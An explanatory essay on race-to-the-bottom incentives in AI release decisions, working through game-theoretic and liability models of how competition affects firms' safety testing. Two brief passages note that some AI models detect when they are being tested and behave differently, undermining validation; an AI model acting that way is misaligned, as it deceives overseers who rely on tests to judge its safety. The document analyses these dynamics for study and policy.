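# Race-to-the-bottom dynamics in AI deployment, and whether differences between firms blunt them

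## The argument and its assumptions

A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm lowers its standards because its rivals do, or may, so that all of them end up with lower standards than they would choose together. In artificial intelligence, the standard at stake is usually validation, the testing a firm does to find out whether an AI system is safe and reliable enough to release or use. The argument is that firms that test for longer lose customers to firms that don't, so every firm tests less. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list such races among the "risk amplifiers" that make the other hazards of AI worse. Critics answer that firms differ, and that a firm which expects to be in business for years has a reputation to protect. Some expect a race to the top, in which one firm's higher standard leads its rivals to raise theirs.

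### One release decision

Suppose a firm has finished training a model and a rival is about six weeks behind. If the firm spent three more months on testing, its engineers would probably find faults, though nobody can say beforehand how serious they would be. But the rival would reach customers first unless it also waited, and the firm cannot count on that.

What the three months would buy depends on the kind of firm. For a developer, a firm that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, validation has four main parts:

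- **Capability tests** measure whether the model can do dangerous things. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*, describe three leading developers that added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they then apply.
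- **Attempts to provoke failures**, or red teaming, put authorised people in the role of attackers.
- **Outside review** lets people whom the developer does not employ examine the model.
- **Staged release** gives the model to a small group before everyone else. It has a price, since other users must wait. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, finds that this price can favour a shorter period of restricted access.

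Longer testing does not increase certainty proportionately. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

A deployer is a firm that puts a model, usually someone else's, into its own product or work. It has to find out whether the system can handle its own cases. Nolla Health, a start-up whose AI has prescribed acne creams in Utah since October 2026, ran more than 10,000 cases through its system beforehand, its medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-checks at least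 10% a month. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Because Nolla works under an agreement with the state, it cannot quietly drop these checks when a competitor appears. The argument about racing starts with firms that have no such agreement and so set the length of their own checks.

### Five premises

1. **Validation costs time and money.** Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count testing, data collection and research into social effects, plus the income a firm forgoes when it decides not to build something. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the premise further and holds that building human-level AI without regard for safety is both faster and easier.
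2. **Being early pays.** A first-mover advantage is the extra market share a firm keeps because it released before its rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace it to users' data, which improve the model and so attract more users, and to the trouble of switching once an AI system has learned a customer's habits.
3. **Buyers cannot see how much validation a firm did.** Airline passengers cannot judge aviation software either, as Askell and colleagues point out, and the inner workings of neural networks are harder still to inspect.
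4. **Part of the harm falls on others.** External harm is the part of the damage from a faulty system that falls on people other than the firm that released it. Liability is the part the firm itself has to pay for. A biased tool for assessing criminal defendants hurts the defendants more than the court that bought it.
5. **All firms seek short-run profit and are alike.** What one firm finds profitable, every firm finds profitable, and none of them cares about the years after next.

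Cost and the reward for speed give a firm a reason to cut validation. Buyers' ignorance and the harm to outsiders let it escape most of the consequences. The sameness of firms then spreads the decision across the market. If any premise is false, a particular step gives way:

| If this is false | This step fails |
|---|---|
| Validation costs time and money | Cutting it gains the firm nothing |
| Being early pays | The rival's release costs the firm little, so it can wait |
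| Buyers cannot see the difference | Buyers avoid the less tested product or pay less for it |
| Part of the harm falls on others | The firm pays for every accident it risks, so haste costs it more |
| Firms seek short-run profit and are alike | One firm's decision to cut no longer implies that the rest will |

Each premise is true in some cases and false in others, most clearly the premise about cost. Much safety work also makes a product better, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that for many types of accident, fierce competition should raise investment in safety. Rare catastrophes are the exception, because preventing something that almost never happens gives a firm no dependable advantage over its rivals.

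The reward for speed is also open to doubt. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for regulators to settle the rules, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge research that finds latecomers often do better. They present their own analysis as a pessimistic scenario that assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues find conditions under which firms release too late because each hopes to learn from the other's experience.

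Making firms pay for more of the harm helps less than one might expect. Choi and colleagues find that competition can still lead to premature release even when liability aligns two firms' joint interest with the public's, probably because a firm gains from taking its rival's market share even though the two firms together do not. Liability is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this "judgment proof problem" alongside the race itself as a cause of too little spending on safety.

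The last premise assumes that firms have short time horizons and that they are alike. A firm with a longer horizon has a reputation premium to lose, the extra profit per period it earns because buyers trust its quality. How much this discourages the firm from cutting validation depends on the detection rate, the chance per period that buyers learn of the cut. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers only to study a "worst case", and say they do not find this picture plausible. Where firms are heterogeneous, differing in aims, time horizon, exposure to losses, customers or position in the race, it does not follow that every firm will cut validation. That does not make the market safe, because a careful firm can keep its standards and still lose its customers to a careless one.

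### From company charters to AI

The race-to-the-bottom argument is older than AI and was first made about governments. In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis applied it to American states in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a US Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. He argued that states had dropped their limits on corporate size and power so as not to lose the revenue and control that came with granting charters, in a race "not of diligence but of laxity." New Jersey let companies hold stock in other companies, and businesses went there for their charters. New York loosened its law in 1890, and in 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have incorporated in New Jersey.

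Later scholars disputed whether such a race does any damage. Ahdieh (2012) compares the two classic positions. William Cary argued in 1974 that states had joined a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders against managers. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that state law gives shareholders what they want, and that competition between states therefore produces a race to the top. The AI developer Anthropic later adopted that phrase for its own strategy. The disagreement depends on who chooses between states and what they can see, much as the AI argument depends on what buyers know.

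Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the main pressure on Delaware, the state that won the contest for incorporations, comes from the federal government, which can take over any big issue. The competing states also serve different customers. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026), in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, expect companies with many scattered shareholders to stay in Delaware while those with a controlling owner look to Nevada and Texas. Delaware's share of companies newly listing on US stock markets fell from 93% in 2020 to 75% in the first half of 2025, according to Macey (2026), in *From First-Best to Least-Worst*. Macey attributes the decline partly to judges hostile to the state's own reforms, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that laxity alone decides where companies incorporate.

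*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) brought the argument to AI. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

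If no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety once μ reaches *en*. A larger μ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. With μ at 1.5 and enmity at its maximum, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
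| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More teams and more information both make the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the two-team risk in the first column from 25% to zero.

Extra teams lower the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at one half, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

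The model has one prize and one winner, so it fits a product market badly. A rival that releases six weeks later still makes sales, and both firms will release again next year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two later models that change the set-up and some of the answers. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms keep choosing how fast to advance, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. That runs against the 2013 result on information, probably because firms that move repeatedly can hold each other to a slower pace only if each can see what the other is doing.

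Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, shifted the question from a single final race to competition between ordinary companies. They asked why drug makers, who also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that market forces, liability and regulation together raise the "bottom" to a tolerable level. They expect each of these to be weaker for AI. Buyers, regulators and sometimes the developers themselves know little about the systems. Harm spreads to people who have no contract with the firm and may be too large for the firm to pay for. Companies can move to another country if one government regulates strictly. If progress comes in sudden leaps, courts and customers will react too late.

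### Two games

Whether this is a trap depends on how each firm ranks the outcomes. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the firm's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which cutting validation pays whatever the rival does, though both firms would be better off if neither cut it:

| | Rival validates fully | Rival cuts |
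|---|---|---|
| **Firm validates fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm cuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival validates, the firm gets 4 by cutting and 3 by validating. If the rival cuts, the firm gets 2 by cutting and 1 by validating. So both firms cut and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both validated. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety dilemmas built on game theory, includes a release decision of this kind, in which an executive whose competitor is weeks from launch ranks rushing alone as the best outcome and delaying alone as the worst.

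An assurance game, or stag hunt, is a situation in which validating fully pays if the rival does so too, and cutting pays only if the rival cuts:

| | Rival validates fully | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm validates fully** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Firm cuts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the firm wants to match its rival, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Askell and colleagues give the general rule. Let *p* be the probability that the rival validates. Validating is worthwhile if its expected payoff, *p* times the payoff from validating together plus (1 − *p*) times the payoff from validating alone, exceeds the expected payoff from cutting. In the assurance game above, *p* must exceed one half. If the payoff from validating alone were −2 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed 0.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, validating is not worthwhile at any value of *p*.

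Outside pressure works by changing the payoffs. If courts or regulators impose a penalty of 2 each time a firm cuts in the prisoner's dilemma, validating gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does (3 against 2 if the rival validates, and 1 against 0 if it cuts). If instead only buyers punish cutting, and only when the other firm visibly did better, the penalty applies only to a firm that cuts alone. The result is an assurance game, in which two firms that distrust each other can still both cut. Repeated dealings have a similar effect, because a firm that cuts today can expect its rival to cut in response.

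To judge which account fits a given AI market, a reader therefore has to settle four questions:

1. Do the incentives favour early release, once market share, the chance of an accident and the firm's liability have actual numbers attached?
2. Are the firms alike in the respects that matter, or does at least one of them face a different table of payoffs?
3. Can reputation discipline them, which requires that buyers find out about cut corners soon enough and care when they do?
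4. What have the firms done so far when a rival was close behind?

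## Calculating whether competition pays firms to release early

Early release wins customers but risks accidents, so whether it pays depends on the size of the gain and the risk. Choi and colleagues built a model that quantifies both. Its two firms are identical and care only about profit, as the race-to-the-bottom argument assumes, yet a race follows only for some values of the gain and the risk.

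### Two firms and two periods

Each firm has just built an AI system, which is either safe or unsafe. In the first period, it can release the system or hold it back for testing. In the second period, a firm that tested releases its system if the test found nothing wrong. If a firm released early, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not.

The unit of account is the profit from selling a safe system to the whole market for one period. Selling an unsafe system to the whole market costs the firm its liability instead. If both firms are on sale at once, each gets half the market, and so half the profit or half the liability. The other inputs are these:

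- **Chance that a system is unsafe:** 0.2.
- **Liability:** 5, or five times the profit from a safe system.
- **Weight on the second period:** the same as on the first.
- **Correlation between the two firms' risks:** 0.5. At 0 the two systems are safe or unsafe independently of each other, and at 1 they always share the same fate. Choi and colleagues expect a positive figure because most AI systems now descend from a few similar models.
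- **Accuracy of the test:** perfect, so it catches every unsafe system.
- **The first mover's retained share, *k*:** the part of the market that a lone early firm keeps after its rival arrives in the second period. At 0.5 there is no first-mover advantage.

The arithmetic below applies the paper's formulas to these numbers, which are illustrative. Choi and colleagues do not estimate them for any real market.

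Both systems are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72. A given firm's system is safe and its rival's is unsafe with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.08. Both are unsafe with the remaining probability, 1 − 0.72 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.12.

**If both firms wait,** neither earns anything in the first period. In the second, a firm gets half the market if both systems are safe (probability 0.72) and all of it if only its own is (probability 0.08). Each firm's expected payoff is 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.44.

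**Both release early.** In the first period each firm has half the market, so it expects 0.8 × 0.5 in profit and 0.2 × 2.5 in liability, a loss of 0.1. By the second period everyone knows which systems are safe, just as if the firms had tested, and each firm again expects 0.44, for a total of 0.34.

**One firm releases early and the other waits.** The early firm has the whole market in the first period and expects a payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. In the second period, it keeps a share *k* of the market if both systems are safe and the whole market if only its own is safe, which adds 0.72*k* + 0.08 to its expected payoff. The late firm expects 0.72 × (1 − *k*) + 0.08.

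Everything now turns on *k*:

| Share kept by first mover (*k*) | Lone early firm gets | Late firm gets | Best choice if rival waits | Best choice if rival releases early | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Wait (0.44 against 0.312) | Wait (0.368 against 0.34) | Waiting always pays |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Wait (0.44 against 0.384) | Release (0.34 against 0.296) | Assurance game |
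| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Release (0.456 against 0.44) | Release (0.34 against 0.224) | Prisoner's dilemma |

At 0.6 there is no race, even though being first wins customers. At 0.8 both firms release early and get 0.34 each, although they would get 0.44 each if both waited. At 0.7 the outcome depends on trust, because waiting is better for a firm only if it thinks the probability that its rival will wait is above 0.44. At 0.75 that probability would have to exceed 0.8.

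The switch points are at *k* values of about 0.64 and 0.78. A firm that releases ahead of a waiting rival loses 0.2 in the first period and gains 0.72 × (*k* − 0.5) in the second, so releasing first is worthwhile only if *k* is above 0.78. If the rival has already decided to release, a firm that follows loses only 0.1, because the two split the market and the accident costs, and it protects the same 0.72 × (*k* − 0.5). Following is therefore worthwhile from 0.64 upwards. Choi and colleagues call the outcome between the two points a race driven by fear of missing out.

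A single firm with the same numbers and no rival would get 0.8 by testing and 0.6 by releasing at once, so it would test. Competition therefore causes any early release in the table. If liability is below 4, however, an untested release is profitable on average, and both a monopolist and two firms acting together would choose it. Reducing competition in such a market would not increase testing.

Applying the model therefore requires estimating how many customers stay with the first product once a second one arrives. Choi and colleagues mention work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the advantage from users' data is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when learning soon levels off. In those cases, *k* would be closer to 0.5. Switching costs would push it up. Part of *k* may also be deserved, since everyone knows that a system still on sale in the second period is safe, and customers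 may pay for that.

### Similar systems and imperfect tests

In the model, firms are less careful when their systems are likely to share the same faults. A head start is worth something only if both firms' products turn out to be safe, and correlated risks make that more likely. At *k* = 0.8, the gain from jumping ahead is 0.192 if the risks are independent, just under the 0.2 a firm loses by it, so the firms play an assurance game. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 0.216 and they play a prisoner's dilemma. The effect of correlation is small here, and *k* matters far more.

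The accuracy of the test matters a great deal too. Suppose that it misses one unsafe system in ten. Two waiting firms now get 0.359 each instead of 0.44, because some unsafe systems pass and cause accidents in the second period. Two early firms still get 0.34. The switch points fall to about 0.53 and 0.67:

| *k* | With a perfect test | With a test that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Waiting always pays | Assurance game |
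| 0.7 | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

If the test catches less than about 88% of unsafe systems, even two firms acting together would release early. Releasing a system is then a better test than the laboratory, because it shows whether the system is safe and the firm can withdraw a bad one. This is a particular concern for AI, because some models behave differently when they detect a test, which can make the test less reliable. The result also assumes that firms can withdraw a bad system, but they cannot always recall a model, especially if other people have downloaded its weights.

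The choice that looks best to the firms may still be bad for the public. Choi and colleagues show that if the total harm from an unsafe system is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases in the first period.

Firms can also err in the other direction and release too late. Change the numbers so that a system is unsafe with probability 0.6, liability equals 1, the two systems always share the same fate, the test catches three unsafe systems in four, and *k* is 0.6. The payoffs are then:

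| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.069 | 0.16 |
| **Firm releases early** | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both released. This prisoner's dilemma leads firms to wait rather than release early. The first firm to release pays to find out whether the technology works, and the other learns the result for free.

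Choi and colleagues find that firms' behavior changes in a regular order as the chance of an unsafe system rises, with the other inputs fixed. At moderate risk firms race, and at higher risk they wait, hoping to learn from each other. At very high risk no firm releases early, and none should. A stronger first-mover advantage moves the boundary between racing and waiting, but only while the chance of an unsafe system is below two thirds (in the version with liability equal to 1 and equal weight on both periods). So the products most prone to a race are those that are probably good enough, or close to it, and whose makers can test them well but lack the time.

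### What liability can do

Let *D* be the total harm that an unsafe system does to society, and *C* the benefit that consumers get from a safe one over and above what they pay, both in units of the firm's profit. A firm compares the chance of safety times 1 with the chance of an accident times its liability, *L*. Society compares the chance of safety times (1 + *C*) with the chance of an accident times *D*. The two comparisons come out the same when

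*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

If consumers gain as much as the firm does, *C* is 1 and the firm should pay half of the harm. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, since it would bear all of the harm but collect only half of the benefit. For a disaster with little consumer benefit to offset it, the right liability is close to the full harm.

In the worked example, a liability of 5 would be exactly right if *D* were 10 and *C* were 1. Society would then get 1.76 if both firms waited and 1.36 if both released early, so both waiting is better for the public as well as for the firms. At *k* = 0.8 both firms still release early, because each gains by taking the other's customers.

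Choi and colleagues therefore propose, as a second step, reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. Public support for open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) gives customers an alternative to the market leader. Giving universities computing power and data should make the technology more varied. They concede that governments have limited means of changing either condition. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they see a case for direct rules on release, such as the EU's AI Act.

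Their formulas also point to a blunter remedy, which is to raise liability above the level that aligns the firms' joint interest with the public's. With *k* at 0.8 and a perfect test, the result is:

| Liability, in units of one period's profit | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Release early, and would do so even if they acted together |
| 4 to 5.08 | Race, as in a prisoner's dilemma |
| 5.08 to 6.16 | Wait if each trusts the other to wait |
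| Above 6.16 | Wait, whatever the rival does |

If liability is above 7.6, firms would wait even if the first mover kept the whole market. The test in this example is perfect, so a careful firm never pays the extra liability. With an imperfect test, a high enough liability would keep useful systems off the market. But if the test catches nine in ten unsafe systems, a lone firm would keep releasing systems that pass until its liability reached 40, well above 7.6.

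The judgment proof problem limits liability more severely, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If its assets are worth three times the profit in question, it will behave as though its liability were 3, even if the courts would award more. That puts it in the top row of the table, where it skips testing with or without a rival. Liability therefore works worst on young companies with little to lose, which may also be the most eager to get to market first.

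The model is useful mainly for separating these cases, and it leaves out a good deal. Firms choose when to release but not how much to spend on making the system safer. Every unsafe system causes its accident in its first period on sale, and the damage stops when the firm withdraws it. Testing takes time but no money. The two firms share customers without cutting prices, although an extension in which competition reduces profits makes a race more likely in part of the range where races already occur. The model includes lost customers only to the extent that they are counted in the liability. Firms with different liabilities or horizons would need different rows of the table.

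### More firms

The two-firm model cannot show whether a market with more firms is more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines this question for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. It finds that as more firms split the same resources, more goes to speed and less to safety, which makes a disaster more likely.

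They also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI and above which it expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm that drops out would suffer in the catastrophe too, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

The effect of giving firms more money or chips also depends on the critical number. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they may also make it safer, because a firm that is not desperate can spend some of the money on safety. In a crowded market, they have the opposite effect on safety. Government limits on access to computing power could therefore do harm when there are few firms and good when there are many. Dziuda prefers limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

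*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier solo paper, reached nearly the opposite result. In its model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the firm stronger in the contest, but the least restricted system determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. A single developer would be fairly careful and two are reckless, but adding more makes them less reckless, because a small increase in strength becomes less likely to change who wins.

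His condition for an equilibrium allows a rough measure of the pressure to loosen restrictions. With *N* firms, and with *w* standing for the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, the pressure is proportional to

(*N* − 1) × *w* / (*N* × (*N* + *w*)).

If winning is worth a tenth as much to firms as avoiding a catastrophe, going from two firms to five cuts the pressure by about a third, and going from two to ten cuts it by more than 60%. But if firms value winning more than avoiding a catastrophe, three firms are more reckless than two. How sharply the contest rewards strength matters even more, because the pressure is also proportional to that. If a slight lead nearly guarantees victory, firms drop every restriction even when the prize is trivial.

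Two assumptions in Polborn's earlier model explain most of its disagreement with the later one. The first is that restraint costs nothing, so a larger field does not leave firms short of money for safety. The second is that risk depends only on the most dangerous system, so a tenth firm that matches the other nine adds none. But validation uses staff and computing power that AI developers could have put into their next model, and ten separately trained systems offer more chances for something to go wrong than one. The later model therefore seems closer to AI on both points, though nobody has tested either model against data.

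*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats the number of separately trained systems as a source of risk in its own right. If every lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as the field grows (Polborn's effect). In the cases the paper calculates, total risk still rises because there are more labs.

The same paper illustrates how strong competition has to be to explain a race. In its example, three labs go from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that beats human experts in every field. Racing labs take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule held all three to the same research effort, set for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each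 lab bears only part of the harm would justify skipping that month only if it lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The wish to beat the other labs has to account for the difference.

The 18 months and the 75% are scenario figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose the speed assumed at the outset. It therefore shows how much rivalry a race of that speed would require, not that such rivalry exists. If the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%, the share of the gap in risk explained by the contest falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

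The two models differ on what one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course. In the three-lab calculation, the rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets part of the benefit that a common rule would bring. Audits alone do not slow any lab in that calculation, because each lab still gains as much from speed.

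### A disaster that strikes everyone

Liability discourages early release because only the firm that causes an accident pays for it. According to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every firm does not have this effect. Tan models two players, each able to deploy AGI first, and compares the leader's payoff with the follower's.

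Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8, and each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The follower gets none of the prize.

- **The leader** expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.
- **The follower** expects −0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Both players expect to lose, but the leader loses 70 less, so each wants to go first. If the disaster were ten times worse, the leader would expect −1,930 and the follower −2,000, which is still a difference of 70. The cost of the disaster is the same in both payoffs, so the difference depends only on the prize, the deployment cost and the chance of success. With a disaster cost of 1,000, the players would rush to deploy for any prize above 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only for prizes above 262.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster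 gets worse.

The subtraction is correct, but it compares two situations in which somebody deploys. If neither player did, each would get 0, which is better than both −130 and −200. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the player does not. He contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before a race begins and find that restraint can be stable when the loss from a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage.

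A further assumption is that the player's own deployment adds no danger beyond that of the rival's. If it instead brought a separate 20% chance of disaster, the combined chance would be 36%. The additional 16 percentage points would raise the player's expected loss by 160, more than twice the 70 it stands to gain. The disaster would then no longer cancel out of the comparison, and a worse disaster would deter deployment more.

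Models that let firms keep adjusting their speed give results closer to that second calculation. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms race when the hazard is low, either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate, and only restraint can last when it is high. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favour restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop, which makes this an assurance game. If the firms cannot quickly see whether the others have stopped, it becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will give way.

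A firm can leave a shared catastrophe out of its calculation only if it believes that its own restraint would change nothing. That belief may be roughly true for a developer with several rivals close behind, but it is much less plausible for one with a wide lead, or for two firms that can watch each other.

Tan offers two remedies. The first is to share the prize. If the follower were sure of 45% of it, the leader in the example would expect −166 and the follower −164, and the rush would end. The second is a private liability on the firm that deploys, which would have to reach twice the cost of the disaster to remove the dangerous range completely. Tan accepts that nobody could collect it after an existential disaster but argues that it would still deter firms beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the limit on what a company can pay, since a firm that could not pay 1,000 has no more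 to fear from a bill for 2,000. The threat might work for lesser accidents, which Tan expects to have the same underlying causes.

### Deployers and their suppliers

The calculation is different for a hospital or travel agency that buys its model from another company, because it rarely competes for a single prize and its accidents tend to be small and frequent. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

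The model has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency decides how much further training to do on its own data, and then the agencies compete for customers. Accidents raise an agency's costs, and more training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

Competition pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than they would choose as a group. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from the others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when customers switch. Under Tsoy's formulas, if doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents and the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), five agencies each aim for about twice as much safety training as they would if they acted together. Two agencies each aim for about 35% more.

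Adding competitors does not always make the product safer. As the market fills up, each agency's sales shrink, and so does the return on its investment. Under the same assumptions, each of five agencies trains about a fifth less than each of two. Competition lowers the absolute level of investment, even though it leads agencies to invest more than is best for the industry as a whole.

The provider is in a weaker position because it recovers only what it can win in bargaining over fees. Its safety work benefits every customer, which ought to make it the natural place to invest. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and does training that carries over only partly to its customers' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula). It then invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. Together, the customers would pay for more investment, but each negotiates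 alone.

As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, they make up the shortfall, so the chatbots are as safe as before but the industry pays more for that safety. The danger is greater where customers do no safety work, because nobody makes up for the provider's underinvestment and the public is exposed to its full effect.

This calculation assumes that the agencies pay for their accidents, through fines or lost business. By Tsoy's formula, an agency that bears only a quarter of the cost aims for half as much safety training as one that bears all of it, on the same assumption about returns. An agency that bears none of the cost has no reason to train or check at all, however strong the competition. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants is closer to bearing none than a travel agency is, because rejected applicants seldom find out what went wrong. When a company bears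 little of the cost, deploying without checking is cheaper, and price competition rewards it.

Fines increase investment by raising the agencies' costs per accident, and a minimum standard above the market level increases it directly. Both cut profits. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Subsidies avoid that but need funding.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so his results cannot settle the dispute about AGI. He also assumes that the agencies are alike, that no firm gains enough from AI to drive the others out, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. In the main model, the provider has no competitor and pays nothing when its customers have accidents, although he reports that making it liable changes little. If the provider were racing a rival to release, the first-mover advantage that his model omits would return,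 and the agencies would be training on top of a rushed model.

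## Testing the assumption that firms are alike

The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model have the same liability, the same patience and the same test, and Tsoy's travel agencies are identical. Real firms differ in at least six ways that are relevant to validation. Some of these differences can stop a race, and others can start one that identical firms would have avoided.

### Where to look for the differences

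Aims and ownership are the easiest to look up. A firm's charter shows whether it is an ordinary company, a nonprofit or a benefit corporation (a legal form that protects managers who put a stated social aim ahead of profit). Filings and shareholder agreements may show who can dismiss the board. Executives' pay deserves as much attention. Dewatripont and Tirole's *The Morality of Markets* (2023) represents a firm's aims by the weight its decision-maker gives to other people's welfare relative to profit. In its model, a manager who keeps a tenth of the profit acts like a full owner who cares ten times as much about others. The paper also cites a study of American nursing homes, which found that private equity ownership raised the short-term mortality of Medicare patients by 10%.

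Exposure to losses is what a failure would cost the firm. Its accounts show what it owns, and its contracts show whether it compensates customers for accidents and up to what limit. Insurance reduces exposure, unless the insurer demands checks of its own. These documents are much more useful for judging exposure to ordinary accidents than to disasters. Oxford Law Blogs gives an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States, which is more than any developer could pay.

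A firm's cash reserves and upcoming financial events indicate its time horizon. A start-up that has nine months of money left, or is about to raise funds or go public, has reason to care about this quarter's launch. So do employees who will soon be able to sell their shares.

Customers differ in whether they would notice skipped checks and whether they would mind. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals has to answer questions about testing before it gets a contract, while one with a free consumer app is seldom asked. The split of revenue between businesses and consumers is a rough guide to this pressure, and large customers' purchasing rules are a better one. But the victims of a faulty system may not be customers, and then pressure from customers does little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual intimate images, which harm the person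 in the picture.

A firm's position in the race is harder to observe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on Armstrong and colleagues' race model, treats a firm's capability as the speed at which it could develop the technology without safety precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Outsiders can compare release dates, benchmark scores and purchases of computing power. But release dates and scores cover only the models that firms have chosen to show, and a firm may be holding back a better one.

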